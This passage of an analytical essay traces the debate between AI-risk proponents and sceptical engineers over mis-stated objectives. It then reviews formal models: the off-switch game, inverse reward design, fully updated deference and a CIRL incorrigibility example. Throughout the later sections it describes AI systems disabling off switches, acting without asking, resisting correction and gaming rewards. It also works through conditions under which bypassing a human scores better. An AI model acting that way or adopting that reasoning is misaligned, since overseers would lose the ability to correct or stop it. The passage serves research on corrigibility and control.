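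This is a good answer to the charge that the wrong people replied, but it does much less to answer Dietterich's main objection, which is about how informative the replies are. Someone who has hardly thought about extinction but is asked for a percentage has to write something, and 5% is a natural way to write "unlikely, but who knows". AI Impacts had conceded in 2016 that such figures could turn out to be a "misuse of small probabilities". Dietterich wanted funding for research that would carefully assess each risk and benefit. He and Horvitz had asked for something similar in 2015.

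His objection applies less to the question about Russell's argument, which respondents could answer without giving a probability or saying anything about extinction.

### The round of December 2024

AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main results. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (about 10%), and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people invited by mistake. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment had doubled to 10%, and 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on.

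Respondents also rated how much various scenarios for the next thirty years worried them. Forty-six per cent called powerful AI with wrongly set goals a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83% for the spread of false information and 77% for the manipulation of public opinion. Many researchers evidently consider mis-stated objectives a serious problem but worry more about what people will do with systems that work as intended.

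Portfolio describes a different survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, that gives Dietterich more support. Asked an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk. The two results are compatible, since a person can give extinction a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about something else. But the gap between them suggests that answers depend partly on whether the survey or the researcher raises the subject.

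### What a count of opinions can settle

Etzioni's claim about what experts believe was wrong, or at least badly overstated. In a survey in the spring of 2016, only weeks after his own poll, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction, and 48% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to reducing the risks of AI, while 12% wanted less. Grace gives two reasons for listening to researchers' guesses about the future, and one is to correct claims like Etzioni's. The public had often heard that nobody in the field was worried, which would have been a good reason for comfort if it were true.

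The surveyed researchers mostly accept that mis-stated objectives are an important and difficult problem, and they doubt that there will be a sudden intelligence explosion. This suggests that Dietterich and Horvitz, who took roughly this position in 2015, spoke for most of the field. The surveys show no comparable support for Etzioni's view that the fear of AI rests on a confusion, although many researchers may have agreed with him that superintelligence was far off.

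AI researchers' forecasts of dates depend heavily on the wording of the question. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave an even chance of this within 45 years. Others were asked when every occupation would be automated, and they put the even chance 122 years away, although occupations are made up of tasks. In the latest round the two dates were 2042 and 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, adds that nobody has a track record at predicting general AI, however much they know about current systems. Researchers' record on easier questions is mixed. In 2016 they expected AI to write a high-school essay by 2026, but chatbots were doing it years earlier.

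The forecasts also expose a problem with Etzioni's 25-year horizon. Researchers gave machines an even chance of becoming better than people at every task within 45 years in the 2016 survey, and within 18 years in the latest one. The threat was therefore beyond his horizon in 2016 but within it by December 2024, though Bostrom's argument had not changed. Under this rule, whether a danger counts as real depends on when researchers are surveyed.

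The respondents also disagree with each other. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of respondents to the latest survey put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 1% or less, while another quarter put it at 25% or more. In 2016, more than half thought they did "not much" disagree with the typical AI researcher about when human-level machines would arrive, though the forecasts varied very widely. People who do not know that they disagree have probably not debated the question, and averaging their answers does not replace that debate.

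Bostrom and the engineers disagree mainly about whether a capable system with a wrong objective would resist correction. None of the people who answered in 2016 had worked with a system capable enough to show them the answer. Dafoe and Russell recalled that on 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's leading nuclear physicist, called the extraction of energy from atoms "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than a day later. Experts have also rightly dismissed many ideas, so the story is not evidence for superintelligence. But most physicists polled that week would probably have agreed with Rutherford, and the result would have reflected his reputation more than the physics of the atom.

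## How the engineering reading became an objection to AI-risk arguments

Some critics concluded that the argument about mis-stated objectives does not describe a machine that anyone would build. In their view, Bostrom and Russell had imagined a program that pursues one hand-written goal to the letter, and real AI does not work that way. This is the programmed-objective charge, and the psychologist Steven Pinker later made a well-known version of it. A reader could mistake it for Dietterich and Horvitz's idea because it closely resembles their story of the car and the airport, but they never made the charge. Of the four engineers, only Brooks came close to making it.

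### Three claims in one

The charge combines three claims about the feared machine:

1. **People write its goal by hand.** Programmers put the goal in directly. The machine does not pick it up in training or think it up for itself.
2. **It has one goal.** It counts paperclips, or minutes, and gives no weight to anything else.
3. **It carries the goal out literally.** It does what the words say even when the speaker plainly meant something else.

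A phone's route planner trained on drivers' ratings may pursue high ratings and nothing else, even though nobody wrote that goal by hand. Programmers could instead write a score that combines travel time, fuel, noise and forty other things. The planner would then have many goals in the ordinary sense, but it could still send heavy traffic past a school if the score left schools out.

The table shows whether each man attributed these claims to the machine in the scenarios he was answering. The Etzioni entries come from his 2014 essay, much of which The Dragon's Tales reproduced, and the Brooks entries come from the long essay on his website, Brooks (2017).

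| Claim about the feared machine | Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015 | Etzioni, 2014 | Brooks, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write its goal by hand | Implied: people "failed to correctly instruct the AI system" | Rejected: the pessimists assume it "will create its own goals" | Implied: "goals set for it by humans" |
| It has one goal | Implied by the example: the passenger mentions only speed | Not discussed | Implied: he quotes Russell on a machine whose "only goal" is paperclips |
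| It carries the goal out literally | Asserted as a fault to avoid: "carrying out commands literally" | Not discussed | Implied, then dismissed as impossible: it acts "without understanding" the problems it causes |

In his 2014 essay, Etzioni accused the pessimists of imagining a computer that makes up its own goals, whereas critics who make the programmed-objective charge accuse them of imagining one that cannot depart from the goal it started with. The two accusations cannot both be true of the same scenario, so anyone who cites the essay in support of the charge has misread it. Etzioni did give examples of software that follows orders too literally, but they played no part in his disagreement with Bostrom.

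### From a bad instruction to a false picture

Dietterich and Horvitz's point about instructions is a concession to the people raising the alarm. Turning it into an objection takes a chain of inference:

1. In the frightening scenarios, people have failed to instruct the system correctly.
2. So the scenarios need a literal-minded machine.
3. No engineer would build a machine that is both so capable and so literal-minded.
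4. So the argument for worry rests on a false picture of AI.

Dietterich and Horvitz said outright that people had failed to instruct the system. They also came close to saying that the scenarios need a literal-minded machine, since their main remedy was a system that reasons about what people intend. But they did not turn this into an objection to AI-risk arguments. They told their colleagues what an AI system "must" do, so they presumably thought that some might build one that does not do it. They also asked for deeper study of how superintelligence could lead to a loss of control.

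Even describing a machine that follows a bad instruction as "literal-minded" goes a little too far, because the term suggests that the machine fails to understand. Bostrom's argument requires only an incomplete objective, and a machine that understands its orders perfectly can still have one. If the danger came from misunderstanding, it would shrink as machines got better at language.

Brooks took the third step. After quoting Russell's sentence on paperclips, he said that no such program could exist "in any version of the real world". Others took the same step for different reasons. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy 2021), a survey of sceptical arguments by a computer scientist who rejects most of them, quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. LeCun discussed a robot that is sent for coffee and destroys everything in its way. He wrote that to build such a robot, people would have to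 be extremely talented engineers but also "extremely stupid and careless", putting no obvious safeguards into its objective.

LeCun's reply is better than Brooks's because he says what the engineers would do. But safeguards written into an objective are part of the specification too. Somebody has to list them, and Weld and Etzioni had found in 1994 how much a sensible list about files on a disk can leave out. LeCun also assumed that designers write the objective. He was objecting to the pessimists' low opinion of engineers, not to their picture of AI.

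Yampolskiy reports a third version, from a critic named Kruel, who argued that each new generation of AI has to be better than rival products at understanding what people mean and doing it, or it will not survive research and the market. This is the strongest of the three, since it does not depend on any one engineer being careful. Yampolskiy answers that being better does not mean being good, and points to the poor quality of most software. A more specific problem is that buyers can only reward what they notice. Competition should remove the car that terrifies its passengers quite quickly, but it protects much less against a system whose objective differs from its owners' wishes in situations that have not come up yet.

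Yorick Wilks, a British computer scientist who worked on language, reached the fourth step in a lecture at Gresham College in London. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, argued that Bostrom's whole case rests on a view of AI with inference and goals "at its centre", although this combination matters far less now that the field relies on big data and machine learning. He thought the paperclip story implausible even for a clip-making robot in somebody's garage.

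Wilks also asked why a superintelligence would have a fixed goal at all. He said that people can program any automaton to have one, but a superintelligence could by definition override its programming, so it would have to choose to keep the goal, and he could not see why it would. Bostrom argues that a capable planner will protect its goal from change. Wilks may have found this unconvincing, but Bostrom derives the fixed goal from how capable planners would behave rather than assuming that programmers will supply it.

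His point about machine learning is more serious. Most of the systems that made news in the 2010s sorted pictures or transcribed speech, and nobody would naturally describe them as pursuing anything. But he was too quick to conclude that the argument fails because programmers no longer write goals. As Etzioni pointed out, training also works towards an objective, the loss function, which people supply. And a system that acquires an aim in training, without anyone having written it down, is harder to inspect than one with a goal in its code, so the absence of hand-written goals is not obviously reassuring.

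### The same language on the other side

The critics did not invent the programmed machine. Russell had described it himself, in a reply to them.

In November 2014 the website Edge published *The Myth Of AI*, an interview with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (Lanier, 2014). He argued that talk of machines taking over was a kind of religion, and that if killer drones ever became a problem, it would hardly matter whether teenagers or an algorithm were flying them. The editor invited comments of up to 500 words, and the list of eighteen contributors includes Brooks, Pinker and Russell.

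Russell's comment came after most of the others. He used the story of Rutherford and Szilard to argue that the gap between "impossible" and "done" is sometimes hours, not centuries "as Rod Brooks suggests". He conceded that people had made many bad arguments for worry, such as crude appeals to faster chips or machines that suddenly become conscious and evil, but complained that several contributors had answered those and ignored the better ones. The better argument concerned a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, meaning decisions that score well on a utility function "presumably, specified by the human designer".

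The rest of the comment, which AI Impacts later summarised for its survey respondents, includes the remark that a system whose objective depends on only *k* of its *n* variables will often set the others to extreme values.

The airport car takes 30 minutes to travel 25 miles at 50 mph and 12 minutes at 125 mph. If its objective counts only minutes, it drives as fast as it can. If the designers add a penalty for endangering pedestrians, the car slows down in town, but it may still wear out its tyres, wake a village or burn a tank of fuel to save ten seconds. This is because *k*, the number of variables the objective counts, has only gone from one to two, while *n*, the total number of variables, is still large.

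This remark needs less than the critics thought:

- **Writing by hand.** The mathematics applies to any objective with something missing, whoever or whatever produced it. Russell did say that a designer would specify it, but he put in the word "presumably".
- **One goal.** The objective may depend on one variable or on fifty. It is "one goal" only in the sense that everything it counts goes into a single score. Critics could fairly attack that assumption, since people do not seem to run their lives by a single score, but it is a long way from a machine that cares about nothing except paperclips.
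- **Literal execution.** Russell's comparison with the genie does suggest a machine that takes orders too literally. In the mathematics, though, the machine does not interpret a request. It gives no weight to whatever the objective leaves out.

So readers would come away with the programmed-objective charge if they took the genie and King Midas for the argument, but not if they followed the sentence about *n* and *k*. Bostrom's institute, FHI, reproduced the statement anyway and introduced it as a description of its own position.

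Russell kept using this language, partly to criticise his own field. In the 2015 Edge essay from which Brooks took the paperclip sentence, he wrote that AI had followed operations research, statistics and economics in treating the utility function as "exogenously specified", or supplied from outside. On this reading, his colleagues really did specify objectives by hand, and he wanted them to stop. Dafoe and Russell used the same language to close their 2016 reply to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review. They wrote that the risk comes from the unpredictable and possibly irreversible effects of deploying an optimisation process "more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives", and need not involve a malevolent consciousness. They credited Wiener with stating the problem clearly in 1960.

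By 2019 Russell was arguing from one of Etzioni's premises. In a New York Times article excerpted by The Lowdown Blog (2019), he wrote that machines, unlike people, have no objectives of their own, and so "we give them objectives". Etzioni had found it reassuring that a calculator never wants anything, but Russell concluded from the same fact that everything depends on the objectives people put in. They could therefore disagree about whether to worry even if they agreed about every machine that then existed.

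According to Preposterous Universe's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, the page for a podcast about his book *Human Compatible*, Russell also proposes that we stop building our own goals into computers and program them to work out our goals by observing how we behave. Dietterich and Horvitz had asked for something close to this in 2015. The proposal considerably weakens the charge, at least against Russell, because he agrees that nobody should build the machine with a fixed, hand-written goal, though he disagrees with Brooks about whether people would.

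### Two replies from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Muehlhauser ran, answered critics twice that winter. The first answer, *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*, came out in November 2014, before Etzioni or Dietterich and Horvitz had published anything on the subject. In it, MIRI replied to three Edge contributors: the physicist Lee Smolin, Pinker, and the writer Kevin Kelly.

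Smolin thought the worry rested on Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, and MIRI replied that it did not. Pinker thought the pessimists were projecting the psychology of an alpha male onto machines. MIRI answered with the example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It would do best by turning all available resources into computers and removing anyone able to interfere, and the same would hold for "almost any goal function you can specify". Kelly doubted that a program would gain anything by making itself unalterable. MIRI replied that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future, an argument Wilks later missed.

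None of this was aimed at the four engineers, not even at Brooks, who was on the same list of contributors. But MIRI did mention, in brackets, the core of the programmed-objective charge, which is that the machine might be smart enough to realise that the goal we gave it isn't what we intended. MIRI called this one of several "common objections" and sent readers to chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom concedes that the machine may well realise this, but answers that its goal is still the one in its code rather than the one the programmers had in mind. So the objection was already familiar, and Bostrom had answered it in print, three years before Brooks raised it in 2017 without mentioning that answer.

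The second reply, MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (January 2015), responds to Brooks's essay "a tool, not a threat" and to the philosopher John Searle's review of Bostrom's book. It argues that the public debate contains three confusions.

One distinction MIRI drew was between the AI of the day and artificial general intelligence. MIRI agreed with Brooks about the former, and said nobody was asking whether "a conspiracy of roombas and chatterbots" could take over the world.

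Another distinction was between a serious risk and a near one. MIRI accepted Brooks's example of the century it took to develop an aircraft that could land on a branch, but replied that Bostrom's argument had never relied on faster chips. It also quoted Kaj Sotala, co-author of the study of 95 predictions that Brooks had used, who found Brooks's confidence in his own forecast hard to reconcile with the study. MIRI suggested that a well-informed person in 1850 had good reason to doubt that anyone would fly within 60 years, but no good reason to be sure that flight was centuries away. Even a long delay might not remove the risk, because if general AI is 200 years off and safe general AI is 250 years off, there is still a gap of 50 years.

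The last confusion was between a machine that makes dangerous decisions and a malicious one. Searle had argued that without consciousness there can be no real malice, and that the chess computer Deep Blue did not know it was playing chess. MIRI replied that Garry Kasparov still lost to it. Its business example was Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 when its defective software, which nobody thought was malicious, made millions of trades in 45 minutes.

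This thoroughly answers Brooks's 2014 essay, covering both malice and timing, but it does not answer his 2017 argument that a machine able to subvert society must understand the people it is harming. Deep Blue shows that a machine can be highly skilled at a game with fixed rules without understanding. Brooks could reply that outwitting a whole society is not such a game. Answering that objection requires Bostrom's reply about the goal in the code.

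MIRI's reply does not mention Etzioni, but two parts of it bear on his essay. MIRI expected economic incentives to make AI more and more autonomous, whether or not machines have aims of their own, and its comparison with Deep Blue also counts against his calculator analogy. In the LessWrong thread that SeekingEternity (2014) started on Etzioni's essay, Muehlhauser mentioned as a "fun fact" that Etzioni had co-written one of the most-read mainstream papers on long-term AI safety, and added that it was not about superintelligence. Dietterich and Horvitz, whose first piece appeared at the end of that January, needed no reply like MIRI's, because they already accepted that people leave things out of objectives.

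MIRI's choice of Knight Capital as an example probably encouraged the engineering reading. The trading software had a bug in the strict sense, and MIRI went on to say that Bostrom's argument "assumes that buggy code can have real-world consequences". An engineer who reads that will think of testing and patches, but Bostrom was describing correct code with the wrong objective.

### Who cited whom

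If the charge had grown out of the four engineers' writings, later critics ought to cite them for it. Few do.

The clearest link among the four is between Brooks and Etzioni. Brooks opened his 2017 essay by praising Etzioni's New York Times article for arguing against hysteria about existential threats, and wrote that both of them had to spend time pushing back on mistaken predictions. He praised Etzioni's approach to regulation, which has nothing to do with machines that follow instructions too literally. *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, the magazine version that most people read, leaves out this link and opens by going straight from hysteria in general to the MarketWatch story about jobs. When Russ Roberts interviewed Brooks about that article in 2018, they began with Amara's law, according to the Econlib transcript.

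The philosopher Nicholas Agar, of Victoria University of Wellington, cited Brooks in an argument against Bostrom. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), Agar accepts that a sufficiently capable machine with a hostile goal would be unstoppable, but denies that progress in AI is likely to produce one. He argues that computers are tools and that people supply the agency. He expects machines to be clumsy when they start to act for themselves, which will give their makers plenty of chances to correct them. If a floor-cleaning robot starts ramming people, programmers can "rewrite any offending lines of code". A footnote recommends Brooks's 2014 essay and its discussion of the Roomba.

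So the documented link covers the tool argument and the argument from gradual progress, but not the programmed-objective charge. Agar repeats Bostrom's examples of goals that go wrong, such as a machine that makes people smile by paralysing their faces, without objecting that they are unrealistic. In criticising Bostrom, Agar himself assumes a programmed machine, since his remedy works only if somebody wrote the behaviour by hand. If a robot had learned to ram people, there would be no offending line of code, and its makers would have to find out what in its training produced the habit.

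People who cited Dietterich and Horvitz disagreed about what the two had said. In 2015, *(misleading title removed)* presented their January piece as "downplaying AI existential risks". Wladawsky-Berger (2017), a blog post by a former IBM executive, treats their points about bugs, cyberattacks and the Sorcerer's Apprentice as work that remains to be done, as Dietterich and Horvitz seem to have meant them, and lists initiatives set up to do it.

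Daniel Weld, Etzioni's co-author from 1994, taught the subject in a similar way. His *Beneficial AI* slides, for a University of Washington course in autumn 2016, listed the "Sorcerer's Apprentice Scenario" under important concerns, with "Specifying Constraints & Utilities" beneath it, and had a separate heading called "Distractions". Dietterich and Horvitz used the same "Sorcerer's Apprentice" label, but Weld may have taken it from elsewhere, since Wiener had told the same tale in 1960. Weld treated mis-stated objectives as a problem engineers should work on, not as a reason to dismiss people who worried about AI.

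After 2018, there is little evidence linking the four to later critics. Wilks came closest to making the full objection, but his reference list contains none of them. Yampolskiy names Etzioni in passing, as a sceptic who was "an early AI Safety leader". For the objection that AI can be just a tool, his footnotes lead to LessWrong, where people had argued about "tool AI" with the charity analyst Holden Karnofsky in 2012, two years before Etzioni's essay. Shared examples explain most of the resemblance between the engineers and the later critics, since everyone involved had read about the paperclips and nearly everyone knew the story of the sorcerer's apprentice.

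One of Brooks's arguments did get into the later literature. Yampolskiy reproduces Russell's list of remarks by AI researchers that Russell thought they would regret on reflection. The list includes the comparison with horses that ended Brooks's 2017 attack on Russell. It does not name Brooks, whose attack had not named Russell either.

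## What formal models say about mis-stated objectives

Engineers remove ordinary faults by testing a system and fixing what is wrong. If a mis-stated objective is a fault of this kind, the worry is mostly about carelessness, and better engineering will deal with it. Since 2015 computer scientists and philosophers have modeled parts of the problem mathematically, which makes it easier to see which faults testing can and can't remove.

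### Building the right system

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) sets out the research programme behind the open letter that Dietterich and Horvitz signed, and both men gave feedback on an early version. Verification ("Did I build the system right?") means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, while validity ("Did I build the right system?") concerns whether a system that meets them also avoids unwanted behaviour.

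A standard proof of correctness shows that if a system's surroundings meet certain assumptions φ, its behaviour meets certain requirements ψ. A system with a valid proof can therefore still go wrong, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong thing to require.

The route planner's three faults fit this scheme. The mix-up of miles and kilometres makes the proof fail, and the traffic past the school comes from a wrong ψ. The bias toward the ring road comes from a false φ, the assumption that tomorrow's roads will resemble the old records.

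Russell and colleagues use an example from the textbook Russell co-wrote, in which a robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible. Because the robot can empty its own container, it does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. They call such errors "ubiquitous" and report a common observation in the field that a correct specification can be harder to write than correct code.

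The formal models also imply that nobody can verify the specification itself, because an engineer would need a separate formal statement of what people find desirable, and if one existed, it would have been used as the specification. Mis-stated objectives are therefore as common as ordinary bugs, but verification cannot remove them.

### Patching the airport car

Engineers can still patch a bad specification when they see what it does. Suppose Dietterich and Horvitz's car must travel 25 miles and can drive at 60, 90 or 125 mph. The risk penalties below are invented for illustration and measured in minutes, so the car can add them to the journey time.

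| Speed | Journey time | Assumed risk cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | 25.0 minutes | 0.1 minutes | 25.1 minutes |
| 90 mph | 16.7 minutes | 1 minute | 17.7 minutes |
| 125 mph | 12.0 minutes | 20 minutes | 32.0 minutes |

A car designed only to minimise journey time drives at 125 mph. When its designers notice and add a penalty for risk, it drives at 90 mph, which is much safer but still illegal, because the objective doesn't include the law.

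The designers could increase the penalty for risk. The penalty at 90 mph would have to exceed 8.4 minutes for 60 mph to score better, and it is hard to justify choosing 8.4 over 1 except by the fact that the car now does what they wanted. Or they could forbid the car to break the speed limit. It would then drive at 60 mph even in thick fog, where that speed may be legal but reckless.

The engineering reading is partly right. Each patch improves the car, and after enough of them it will probably drive well on the roads its designers have tried. But the designers made each patch after the omission had shown up in the car's driving, on a test track or a street, and the patch worked because the car did not interfere with the correction.

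### A model of asking for directions

Dietterich and Horvitz's other remedy was a car that can detect when to stop and "ask for directions". *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, turned this idea into a small mathematical game. Its purpose was to test some critics' claim that a machine will not resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to preserve itself.

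The game has a human and a robot, and the robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off. The human gains an amount U, which may be negative, if the action goes ahead, and nothing otherwise. The robot's objective is the human's gain, but only she knows U, so the robot has to estimate how likely its possible values are.

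Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

- **Acting alone** is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- **Switching itself off** is worth 0.
- **Asking** a human who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she stops the bad action.

The general result compares asking with the better of the other two options. Call the difference Δ. If the human allows the action exactly when U is at least zero, then

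Δ = min( E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) ) ≥ 0.

E is an average and P is a probability. The first term is the expected gain from the good cases and the second is the expected loss from the bad ones, so in the example Δ is 6, the smaller of 6 and 8. Asking is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes. This holds even if the robot is nearly sure that the action is good, though the advantage shrinks as it becomes surer.

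The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The robot must have the human's gain as its objective. The human must know U and never make a mistake. The robot decides only once, asking her has no downside, and her answer is its only source of information about what she wants. The robot must also treat being switched off as evidence of what she wants. If it regards this as a random event, like a lightning strike, it has no reason to leave the switch alone.

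Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a robot that is certain of U. It has nothing to learn by asking, so it will leave its switch working only if the human never errs. Like the machine in Bostrom's story, it has a fixed objective and resists correction without any instinct for survival. The critics' claim that resistance requires such an instinct is therefore false in this model.

### People who make mistakes

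If the human gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time, asking is still best at the original odds, since it is worth 0.6 × 0.75 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.25 × 20 = 2.5. But if the robot puts the odds at 0.9 and 0.1, acting alone is worth 9 − 2 = 7 and asking is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.25 × 20 = 6.25, so the robot does better for the human by not asking her.

At these odds, the robot stops asking once she errs more than about 18% of the time. If it is 99% sure, the limit is 2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a general version for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

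Δ = σ² × R − |μ| × P(C).

R measures how closely the human's decisions follow U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to ask the human when it is uncertain and she is reliable. It has less reason to ask when the stakes look large and she often overrules it.

Sometimes a machine is plainly right not to ask. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proved that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that works out what she wants can do better for her than one that follows every order. It credits Weld and Etzioni (1994), among others, with suggesting earlier that a machine should sometimes disobey.

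The robot itself judges whether a person is too irrational to obey, as a toddler might be. Designers cannot fix this problem just by making the robot less certain of its objective, because a robot that is too uncertain becomes useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that added uncertainty reduces a robot's value faster when it has more actions to choose from, so the trade-off between uncertainty and usefulness should be worse for a general assistant than for a vacuum cleaner.

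The philosopher Neth (2025) showed in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a small rate of human error can make it better for an assistant to act without asking. In one example, an assistant is deciding whether to book its owner an expensive hotel, and believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answers are reliable. If her answers are misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, because she misspeaks or is fooling herself about what she likes, the assistant does better to book without asking.

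Neth also doubts that real machines will value information as the theorem requires. The theorem assumes an agent that is certain to update its beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes, which is NP-hard. Dietterich had used the same kind of complexity result to argue against an intelligence explosion, but here it weakens one of the reassuring arguments.

Even a perfectly rational human may lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that deletes files, the task on which Etzioni's softbot went wrong. The user knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth +3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, where it fails harmlessly. New code is worth +5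 on the new system and −5 on the old one, which it crashes.

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which gives them an average payoff of 1. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which averages (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 1.75. An assistant can therefore serve its user well and still bypass her. Garber and colleagues found that obvious remedies can backfire, because giving the user more information, or the assistant less, sometimes makes the assistant ask less often. If the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, though, it can always defer without loss.

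### Reading the objective as evidence

A car can ask whether to drive at 125 mph only if something makes it uncertain about its objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a source of that uncertainty by treating the written objective as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations she had in mind when she wrote it.

"Inverse Reward Design" (2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to cross dirt and grass and reach a target. She writes a reward function, a formula that scores what the robot does, but does not consider that the robot might meet lava. A formula that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour everywhere she tested, so the robot should treat both as equally good guesses at what she meant.

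The mathematics runs in three steps:

1. **Model the designer.** The probability that she writes a formula w, if what she really wants is w*, is proportional to exp(β × V). V is how well a robot following w would do in the test environment, judged by w*, and β is how good she is at writing formulas.
2. **Invert the model.** Bayes' rule then gives the robot a probability for each possible w*, given the formula she wrote.
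3. **Plan cautiously.** The robot draws a sample of likely formulas and chooses the path that does best under the worst of them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the new method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that took the formula literally often drove into the lava, while those using the new method mostly avoided it, even when they had only raw sensor readings and no category for lava. Both did worse when the reward depended on a program that sorted terrain into dirt, grass and target. The program could label a lava square as a target, which misled the literal robots. The new method's inference was also harder, because it had to work from behaviour planned on terrain the program had already sorted. The researchers also tested a simple case of reward hacking, in which two sensors that had always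 agreed began to disagree. The robot went to the target that both sensors still identified.

If the airport car's designers had tested it only in traffic that never exceeded 60 mph, the objectives "minutes only" and "minutes plus safety" would have given identical results. A car using this method would therefore be uncertain which objective was intended at 125 mph, even if nobody had noticed beforehand that safety was missing. This is probably the best formal version of Dietterich and Horvitz's demand that a machine reason about what people intend.

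A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the robot would need to ask the designer further questions. They also admitted that the method works well only if the candidate rewards the robot considers include something close to the true one.

### A machine that has finished learning

A car that asks questions learns from the answers, and it may eventually have no questions left. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, bases an objection on this. Suppose a machine considers three possible objectives equally likely and believes that people know which is right. It starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers reach for the off switch, and concludes that the first is wrong. Letting them switch it off now looks sensible, because they know the right objective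 and the machine doesn't.

But the machine could instead avoid the switch, study people until it knows the right objective, and then pursue that objective better than they could. Uncertainty gives it a reason to defer only while being switched off is the best way to use what people know. According to Arbital, a machine that can foresee the end of its learning may also behave as if it had already finished. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves written that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn, and only then decide.

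Defenders of the approach reply that a machine that has learned the right objective does no harm by staying on, because it is doing what people want. They argue that it can settle on a harmful objective only if the right one was missing from its candidates or it misread the evidence. They therefore see the list of candidates as the main problem and deference as a side issue. Arbital's entry largely agrees that, with a starting set that reliably led to people's real values, programmers could tell the machine to improve itself as fast as it liked. But it says that, as of 2017, nobody had proposed such a set that survived criticism.

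The reply seems correct, but it isn't very comforting. People want an off switch in case the designers got something wrong, and this one is sure to work only if the designers got the list of candidate objectives right, so the specification problem has moved again, from the objective to the list. A machine still has some reason to defer to people, because it may know exactly what they value but lack a fact that they have. For example, a car that fully understands its passenger may not know, as the passenger does, that a bridge closed this morning.

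In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model leaves out features people care about obeys less than it should, while one with extra, irrelevant features obeys more. Designers should therefore include too many features rather than too few. They also found that a robot using one simple method of estimating preferences should nearly always obey the first order it receives, so if it would refuse, its model is probably missing something.

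*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how one wrong sign in a robot's code can make it ignore human instructions. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between an option worth 1 for certain and one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. There is a one in ten chance that a programmer has typed a plus for a minus, which makes the robot calculate that the risky option is worth 2 or 54. It then takes that option whatever anyone says. The bug and the −50 case coincide 5% of the time, which lowers the robot's expected value by 2.5. Since the robot can never gain more than 2, its expected value is negative whatever instructions it receives.

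Adding an off switch that the robot may choose to obey changes nothing, because the faulty robot expects to gain by carrying on. Wiring the robot to stop on command helps. The human orders the safe option, stops the robot if it goes for the risky one, and gets 0.9 on average. But if the robot can reach the risky option by a route on which the switch doesn't work, the faulty robot takes that route and the loss returns. Etzioni's "impregnable" off switch would have to cover every such route.

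Dietterich and Horvitz listed bugs and the Sorcerer's Apprentice as separate risks. Carey's wrong sign is an ordinary bug that a tester could quickly find and fix, but because it is in the objective, it produces a machine that ignores the order to stop. So even someone who expects only ordinary bugs has a reason to worry about the fourth step of Bostrom's argument.

### How far proof can go

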